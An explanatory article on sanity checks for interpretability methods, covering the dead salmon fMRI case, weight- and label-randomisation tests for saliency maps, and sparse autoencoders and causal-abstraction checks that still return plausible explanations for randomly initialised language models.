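# Sanity checks for new interpretability methods: do their outputs reflect the model or the method?

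## What does an interpretability method measure besides the model?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by looking at what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and no programmer wrote down what any of them means. Researchers therefore build interpretability methods, which take a network and return something a person can inspect, such as a map laid over a picture, groups of similar words, a list of features or a sentence of description. That output also depends on the text or images the researcher fed in, the method's settings and whoever reads the result. A sanity check is a test that a sound method must pass, such as giving different results for two networks that certainly differ, but passing it does not prove the method right.

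### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Brain imaging met the same difficulty earlier, and AI researchers still borrow its most famous example. In June 2009, Craig Bennett and three colleagues presented a poster about a salmon at a brain-mapping conference in San Francisco. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett had bought the fish at a local market in 2005 and scanned it an hour later at Dartmouth College, for a project on scanning protocols. His group had already scanned a pumpkin and a dead bird. He ran the salmon data through statistical software only in 2008, while preparing a presentation about false positives.

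A functional MRI scanner records a signal tied to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge what the people were feeling. The software compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tries. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels met this threshold, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity. The later journal article of the same title, also by Bennett and colleagues, adds a smaller cluster in the spinal column.

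Each test was sound on its own, but 8,064 tests, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, produce about eight false alarms in pure noise. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false alarms tend to form clumps that look like an active region. A typical scan volume has about 130,000 voxels, which makes at least one false alarm almost certain. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25. Every major software package offered such corrections, yet about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* did not use them.

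The result was obviously wrong because everyone already knew the right answer. The fish served as a null model, a system that lacks the property under study, so a method should find nothing in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to AI. It uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that still returns an explanation when the system contains no relevant mechanism. It lists popular methods that do this on networks with random weights, and proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates.

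### What is inside the network, and three ways to read it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word pieces or symbols. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, the last of which produces a probability for each possible next token. The layers transform the lists using weights, or parameters, which stay fixed after training. The values they compute for a particular text are called activations. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, so the activations for "bank" after "river" differ from those for "bank" after "savings". Researchers therefore often study a token in context, meaning the token together with the text before it.

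Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, so two seeds give two versions of the same model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Model scale is the number of parameters, so a 14M model has 14 million. Researchers can compare models across seeds, checkpoints and scales, but they often don't. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most work on circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, studies a single model and often a single checkpoint. Researchers typically don't know whether a circuit found in one model also exists in the next size up or under another seed.

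An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts are tokens for a language model and pixels for an image classifier, where the map appears as bright patches over the picture. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "dog" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The map shows where the output was sensitive, but the viewer has to supply the reason.

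A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. To test whether the activations encode a film review's sentiment, the researcher runs labelled reviews through the network, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on most of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists confusing the presence of information with its use among the known failures of probing.

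A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few active units out of many. The idea, according to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), is that a body of text may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes an SAE that takes an activation vector h, computes z = σ(Wh + b), and reconstructs h as ĥ = W′z + b′. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is called a latent. An SAE can have many thousands of latents, so a language model usually labels each one by reading the texts on which that latent is most active and writing a short description.

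### Four sources of an output

With these pieces in place, the dependence is easy to write down:

output = f(model, input data, settings and random choices, reader)

To draw a conclusion about the model, researchers have to hold the other three fixed or show that they do not matter. Anything in the output that comes from one of those three is an artefact. For example, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) studies how compressing a model's weights affects its latents. It uses one unchanged SAE throughout, so variation in SAE training cannot explain the changes.

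Input data alone can produce a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and recounted an event, and those from a collection of novels described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. The model's weights were the same each time. The team attributes the differences to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together there, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. In support of this, annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 20 of 25 neurons. The samples are small,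 and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the results came without confidence intervals, but they give no evidence that neurons show patterns more often than random directions.

Labels on SAE latents have a related weakness. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took latents whose labels name a meaning and gave the model the same sentences in other forms. The latents failed to respond to the Serbian versions up to four times more often than to English rewordings, and the labels don't indicate this gap. Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound because the selection of latents favoured English and Russian.

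An interpretability method's output can depend on its settings. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, without using a language model. An SAE with 4 latents divided the circle into a few arcs, and SAEs with 8 or 24 divided it more finely. A circle has no natural divisions, so the number of arcs reflected the researcher's choice of SAE size rather than any real parts of the circle. The output can also depend on the random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different latents, although those latents spanned similar spaces.

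An interpretability method's results can also reflect the person who reads them. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed sets of ten randomly drawn sentences in with the others, without telling the annotators which sets were random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), and only one did in another 11 (38%). Recurring topics in the corpora may explain the sets where both saw a pattern, but the sets where only one did seem more likely to reflect the reader. Suggestions can also influence a reader. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert who could find no concept in the texts behind one latent adopted a machine-written candidate label, "careful examination of records". After rereading the texts, the expert found several mismatches and marked the label for revision.

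Some methods feed the activations of one model to another, called a verbalizer, which describes them in words. These descriptions can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a verbalizer facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, and then gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. A faithful description would include none of them. One technique, LIT, produced the invented facts in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the question, and another, Patchscopes, in 24 to 50%. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, because the invented people shared a small pool of answers and Patchscopes is counted as correct if any of its many attempts is right. Even so, much of what appeared to describe the target model came from the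 verbalizer.

More training does not necessarily fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that under the standard training recipe, such descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also picked up more unsupported details. A better test is to change only the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same verbalizer and text with three versions of a base model, each with its own concealed word. The verbalizer gave three different answers, which it could not have done by merely paraphrasing the text.

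### Two kinds of error

Researchers often compare networks, for example to learn whether a model changed during training or whether a large one handles language differently from a small one. A method can mislead them by showing a difference between models that do not differ in the property under study, much as the uncorrected salmon analysis showed a difference between photographs and rest. It can also return matching outputs for models that do differ in that property.

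| | Method returns matching outputs | Method returns different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **The models do not differ in the property** | Correct | False difference |
| **The models differ in the property** | Missed difference | Correct |

Each check uses a pair of models from a single row, so it can expose only the error in that row. A method that returns the same list of features for every network passes every check on models that do not differ, while one that returns random numbers passes every check on models that do. Comparing a trained network with a copy whose weights are random belongs in the bottom row, since those two certainly differ. Passing that check does not show whether the method also reports differences between models that do not differ.

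A stricter threshold produces fewer false differences but misses more real ones, so it does not solve the problem. Bennett and colleagues warn that in their own field, the Bonferroni correction, the best-known remedy for multiple tests, ignores the correlation between neighbouring voxels. It is therefore stricter than necessary and misses real effects.

Missed differences are harder to notice, since a method that cannot detect a property still returns a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from a study of how chat models refuse harmful requests. The measurement scored how far a direction in activation space lies within the subspace that carries moral content. Just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct begins its reply, directions already identified as moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile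 for random directions (0.557). The moral directions were a positive control, a case where the property is present and the method should find it. Without this control, a low score for the refusal direction would have looked like evidence that refusal lies outside the moral subspace. Because the control failed, the measurement could not show that any direction lies outside that subspace at that position, where the activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions.

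Even a method that passes in both rows may be worthless. A program that printed a model's parameter count would return the same output for two seeds of one model and different outputs for a small model and a large one, but it would explain nothing about either. Failing a check shows that the output can't support the claim in that setting, while passing only rules out one way of being wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about the scores used to rate SAEs, which can be reliable and distinguish one SAE from another without measuring whether either has recovered the model's features.

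New methods need sanity checks most. An older method may have a record of correctly identifying what a network was doing in cases where researchers already knew from other evidence. The inventor of a new method usually has only outputs that look sensible, which are weak evidence, since the annotators also found patterns in random sentences. The inventor has probably also chosen the settings whose outputs looked best, which favours plausible results whether or not they come from the model.

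## What did randomising a network's weights reveal about image explanations?

By 2018, researchers had proposed many ways to produce attribution maps, also called saliency maps, for images, often guided by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps would change if they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Weight randomisation has since become a common test of new attribution methods, although researchers still dispute what it measures.

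### Two ways to remove what a network has learned

In the first test, the researcher computes a map for a trained image classifier, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then computes the map again and measures how similar the two maps are. If the map stays the same, it does not reflect the change in the weights. The researcher then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights remain, a procedure called cascading randomisation. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

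The second test removes the link between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the labels in a training set, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If the maps for this network match those for a network trained on the true labels, they explain nothing about how the shape of a 3 leads to the answer "3".

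The team ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs, randomising it in 17 steps. Inception v3 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and uses the same weights at every position. They also used a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, which has no such filters, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). The label test used only these two simpler datasets. The main methods and their results in the weight test were:

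| Method | How it scores a pixel | Map after weight randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the class score if the pixel becomes slightly brighter | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, combined into a coarse patch | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline stayed, signs changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the pixel's change in value | Outline stayed, signs changed |
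| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at many steps on the way back through the network | Barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Barely changed |

The team measured how similar two maps were in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which orders the pixels in each map by score and gives 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One uses signed scores, and the other uses absolute scores, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and covariance of matching patches. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, the team compared gradient maps for 50 images with pure noise, and all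 four results were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which maps changed

The clearest failure involved an Inception v4 network that estimates bone age from X-rays of children. The team drew Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor would learn nothing from the trained network's map about what the network had learned.

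Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation with the original maps stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Grad-CAM passed, but its result also depended on the measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps were among the most similar to the originals, as were those of the two methods that failed.

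In the label test, gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still had positive scores across most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps again kept the digit's shape, but the signs of their scores changed.

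The 2018 paper shows most of these results as curves. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the weight test on 565 ImageNet images and gives exact values. It compares each trained network with a copy in which every convolutional and linear layer has random weights. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The rank correlations use absolute scores, and values near zero mean the map changed.

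| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |

LRP-ε is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs according to their contributions. KernelSHAP hides groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and estimates how much each group affects the score. The comparison doesn't include Guided Backpropagation, but its results for the gradient, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients agree with those from 2018.

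### How a map can show edges without the learned weights

An edge detector highlights sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no trained network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some attribution maps. Objects have edges, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photo will take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

Multiplying by the input can produce such a picture. Background pixels in MNIST images are zero, so gradient × input gives them a score of zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out. When the team multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure still dominated the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) removed the multiplication from Integrated Gradients and found that the method then responded to weight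 randomisation.

Convolution can produce edges even in a plain gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The network applies the filter at every position, keeps the positive results, replaces negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU) and adds everything up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1,

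where w_km are the filter's nine weights and a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat region, a is the same at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, a is 1 at some positions and 0 at others, and the gradient takes different values. The edge therefore shows up for almost any choice of weights. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

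Guided Backpropagation has a further problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), which found that under certain conditions the method partly reconstructs its input and does not depend on the network's weights. A network with one hidden layer is enough to see how this can happen. Let its output be

S(x) = Σ v_k · max(0, w_k · x).

The gradient is the sum of v_k w_k over the active units, those with w_k · x > 0. If the weights are random, v_k is negative about as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the terms with negative v_k. Each remaining w_k has a positive dot product with x, so it points partly in the direction of x. In the sum, the parts along x accumulate and the rest tend to cancel. The sum therefore resembles the input image, and a different set of random weights would give much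 the same picture.

### How the same two maps can pass or fail

In a simplified example, an image has five pixels with brightness 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and every gradient is either +1 or −1. The method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the trained network | +5 | −4 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Score from the random network | +5 | +4 | −3 | +2 | −1 |

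With signed scores, the pixels rank 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 in the first map and 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 in the second, counting from the lowest score. The squared rank differences sum to 20, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0, and the method passes. With absolute scores, the pixels rank 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in both maps. The correlation is then 1, the highest possible, and the method fails.

Integrated Gradients failed the weight test when its scores were compared as absolute values, but passed when Sundararajan and Taly (2018) repeated the test with signed scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Both versions of the test are valid. If a heatmap uses different colours for positive and negative scores, the signed version tests what the viewer sees. The failure still counts for the many published heatmaps that show only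 absolute values.

The similarity measure matters just as much. Suppose a method divides an image into four regions and scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the trained network, but 2, 4, 1 and 3 for the random one. The rank correlation is zero, but the borders between the regions are in the same places in both maps, so the maps look very similar on a measure of edges. The same thing happens with KernelSHAP on real images. On VGG-16 its rank correlation is 0.075, close to the gradient's, while its HOG correlation, which compares edges, is 0.868, the highest of any method. *Playing the Network Backward* traces this to the superpixels, the regions that KernelSHAP scores. KernelSHAP computes them from the image alone, so randomising the weights can change their scores but not their shapes.

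### Does the task decide the result?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the 2018 tasks made some methods look worse than they are. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network does. The maps for the two networks could then match even if the method described both correctly. ImageNet may have a milder form of this problem, since many of its photographs show a single object in the centre. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps.

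They therefore built tasks in which the trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out. In one, the network classified digits by whether the bottom half was missing. In another, each input combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network fine-tuned on this task, but both pictures for a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

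Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. They don't make its maps of ordinary photographs more useful, because a user still could not tell from those maps whether the network was trained or random. The task also can't fully explain why Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test, since the gradient passed it on the same images.

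### What remains when only the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between weight randomisation and a second test, occlusion, which covers the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the network's prediction falls. If a map is right about what matters, covering those parts should make a large difference. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation does much worse than all three on weight randomisation. Occlusion is also imperfect, because partly blurred images look unlike anything in the training data and different ways of covering a region give different results, as the team acknowledges.

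They found that part of the reason is that cascading randomisation starts at the output, which leaves the lower layers trained for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should not highlight that pixel before or after randomisation. The team kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not grass or the surface of a lake.

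Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues considered two equal-sized groups of activations feeding into a neuron with random weights. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised a layer in ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The network's behaviour had barely changed, so a good map should have stayed nearly the same.

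This is a convincing reason not to expect large changes after the first few steps, but a weaker defence of maps that stay the same when every layer is random, as in the X-ray example.

The team's other criticism concerns the similarity measures. For two matching patches A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the second factor. Binder and colleagues prove that when the patch means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. A method that printed fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps may owe part of their success to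 it.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström and others proposed two revised versions of the test, first in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and then at greater length in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024). The second paper calls the original the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT. It recommends randomising from the input upwards, or comparing only the trained network with a completely random one, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the old map.

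Smooth MPRT reduces noise in the maps by adding slight random noise to an image 50 times and averaging the 50 resulting maps. It then compares the averages for the trained and randomised networks. Gradient-based methods did noticeably worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while Guided Backpropagation's results hardly changed. The gradient's advantage in the original test was therefore partly an artefact of the measure. However, the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only around a tenth of the gap.

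Efficient MPRT does away with comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result of the test is

(ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained.

If the trained network's scores fill four bins equally and the random network's scores fill eight equally, the relative increase in entropy is (log 8 − log 4)/log 4 = 0.5. A positive value counts in the method's favour, on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map.

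Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. None came close to the entropy of a random map, and no method was best throughout. The new measure has its own weakness, because a histogram does not record where in the image each score lies. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map would look completely different but the result would still be zero. Efficient MPRT avoids rewarding a lack of correlation between maps, but it can miss a change that the original test would have detected.

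### How researchers use the test in 2025 and 2026

The test is now a routine part of evaluating attribution methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and includes versions that randomise all the weights, single layers, or layers in either order. It also describes a complementary test by Kindermans and colleagues, which alters a network without changing its behaviour, so any change in the map is spurious. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list failed sanity checks among the common problems with attribution methods. They link these problems to the mathematical assumptions behind each method, and propose that studies state those assumptions as part of a ten-item checklist.

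Some researchers still read too much into passing a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier designed to show which patches it uses. Its maps changed greatly under cascading randomisation, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong patches. Checking that requires other evidence, such as images with a planted feature that the network is known to use.

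*Playing the Network Backward* takes more account of the criticisms. It bases its main comparison on full randomisation, leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and reports two other measures side by side. But its random copies keep some trained parts, including the normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The paper also reports a poor result for the basic version of its own method, whose maps on ViT-B/16 kept a rank correlation of 0.454 after randomisation, the highest of all the methods tested.

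The paper then looked for where the method loses the difference between the networks. The method traces many weighted paths from the output back to the pixels, and the map shows only the total weight arriving at each pixel. After randomisation, the paths differed from the original network's paths about as much as those of two unrelated random networks differ from each other, even though the maps still looked alike. The paths therefore reflected the new weights, but the method lost that information when it added up the paths to draw the map. The paper still counts the map as a failure, since the map is what a user sees.

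## Can methods for language models tell a trained network from a random one?

The weight test carries over to language models almost unchanged. A copy of a model with random weights can't predict text, so it has no learned grammar, facts or skills for a method to find. Researchers have still obtained plausible explanations of random copies from SAEs, from probes and from causal methods, which alter a network's activations and measure how its output changes.

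### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open transformer language models that differ in size but share their training data. They used the models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE took as input the residual stream at one layer, which is the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. The SAE had 64 latents for every number in this list, or 262,144 latents for the largest model, and kept only the 32 most active latents for each token.

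For each model size, the team compared the trained model with the four altered versions listed in the table. An "embedding" is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random, in the same way |
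| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Trained |
| Control | Trained | Fresh noise every time a token appears |

In the control, the word "paper" enters the network as different numbers each time it appears, so the activations carry no information about the text. Descriptions of the control's latents should therefore do no better than chance.

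The team scored 100 latents from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent. It then received texts with some tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

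At every model size, the random networks' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The paper plots the averages as curves and also lists scores for a few randomly chosen latents from Pythia-6.9B. For the ten from layers 0 to 16, the average works out at 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the re-randomised model that kept its embeddings and 0.51 for the control. Ten latents are too few to measure the gap between trained and random, but a researcher who saw only the 0.83 would have no reason to suspect a random network.

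Measures of reconstruction, such as the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, gave similar results. The results held when the team trained SAEs on ten times as much text and when it varied their size. One common measure is how much worse a model's predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It can't be used to compare trained and random models, because a random model predicts badly either way.

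The team also trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and allowed only four to be active at once. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar auto-interpretability scores.

### What the scores miss

A random transformer still gives each token its own embedding, and its random layers process that embedding in much the same way wherever the token occurs. An SAE can therefore find a direction that represents "papers" or "trainers". A description of that direction can score well just by identifying the token, even if it is wrong about everything else. For example, one latent from a re-randomised model responded to "hand". Its description referred to body parts and objects held in the hand, "often implying direct human action or involvement". The description scored 0.917, even though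 three of the five example texts contained the phrase "on the other hand".

Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained model's latents were more abstract. To test this, they calculated the same kind of entropy that Efficient MPRT uses for maps, but from the share of each latent's total activation that fell on each token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to only one token, such as "papers", and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained model, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent ideas that many different words can express. In the random networks, it tended to stay low. In the printed examples, average entropy rises from 0.03 at layer 0 to 0.48 at layer 16 in the trained model, but falls from 0.16 to 0.08 in the re-randomised one.

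Entropy and score together are more informative than entropy alone, because the control had high entropy at every layer without having learned anything. Its latents responded to a wide range of tokens with no pattern that anyone could describe. In random networks, latents that responded to many tokens generally got poor descriptions, such as one with entropy 0.367 and a score of 0.660. Only the trained model had latents that were high in both. One responded to numbers in street addresses and similar references (0.414 and 0.957), and another to words about funerals and death (0.544 and 0.867). Averaging the scores hides these latents among the many that respond to a single token.

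The paper first appeared in 2025 under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. An early version took the results as a sign that SAEs offer "limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It concludes only that a high average score can't show that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model, though they may well have. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because the entropy results do show a difference between the two sets of latents. It is still a problem in practice, because many researchers have used these average scores to argue that their SAEs work.

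### Why a random network's activations look sparse

The success of SAEs on random networks needs explaining, because random weights might be expected to turn text into noise. Heap and colleagues propose that text is already sparse and that random layers preserve this. Suppose that a token's embedding x combines a few active features out of many:

x = Dz + ε,

where z lists how active each feature is and is mostly zeros, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

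Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few entries of z are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE trained on the new activations can still find them.

The other possibility is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. To test this, the team generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. SAEs described the input data with much sparser activity than they needed for random noise with the same mean and variance. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through the network, and the outputs were fairly sparse in both cases. Sets of word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

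The team doesn't decide between the two explanations, and both effects could contribute. But the control suggests that sparsity created by the layers can't by itself account for the auto-interpretability scores. If the input is noise, any sparse pattern in the output is unrelated to the text, so no description of the text can predict it. Good scores seem to require each token to have the same embedding every time it appears.

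### Fitting an algorithm to a network that can't do the task

SAEs only describe activations. A claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm should be harder to satisfy, because researchers can intervene on the network and check whether it responds as the algorithm would. Causal abstraction is a framework for such checks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that random networks can pass these checks too.

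One of their tasks gives a network four items and asks whether the two pairs agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and finally compares the two answers. To test whether a network does this, a researcher runs it on two inputs:

| Input | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Correct answer |
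|---|---|---|---|
| A A, B C | Yes | No | No |
| D E, F F | No | Yes | No |

If the algorithm takes its left-hand result from the second input and its right-hand result from the first, neither pair matches and the answer becomes yes. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network by copying the activations thought to hold the left-hand result from the run on the second input into the run on the first. The swap succeeds if the network then answers yes. The share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

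The researcher also has to find out where the network stores the left-hand result. A method called distributed alignment search trains an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations h as a new list of numbers. The first few numbers are supposed to hold the result. The swap then produces

h′ = φ⁻¹(first numbers of φ(h₂), remaining numbers of φ(h₁)),

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs, and the network continues from h′. Training adjusts φ until as many swaps as possible succeed. In the original method φ is linear, essentially a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in its activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

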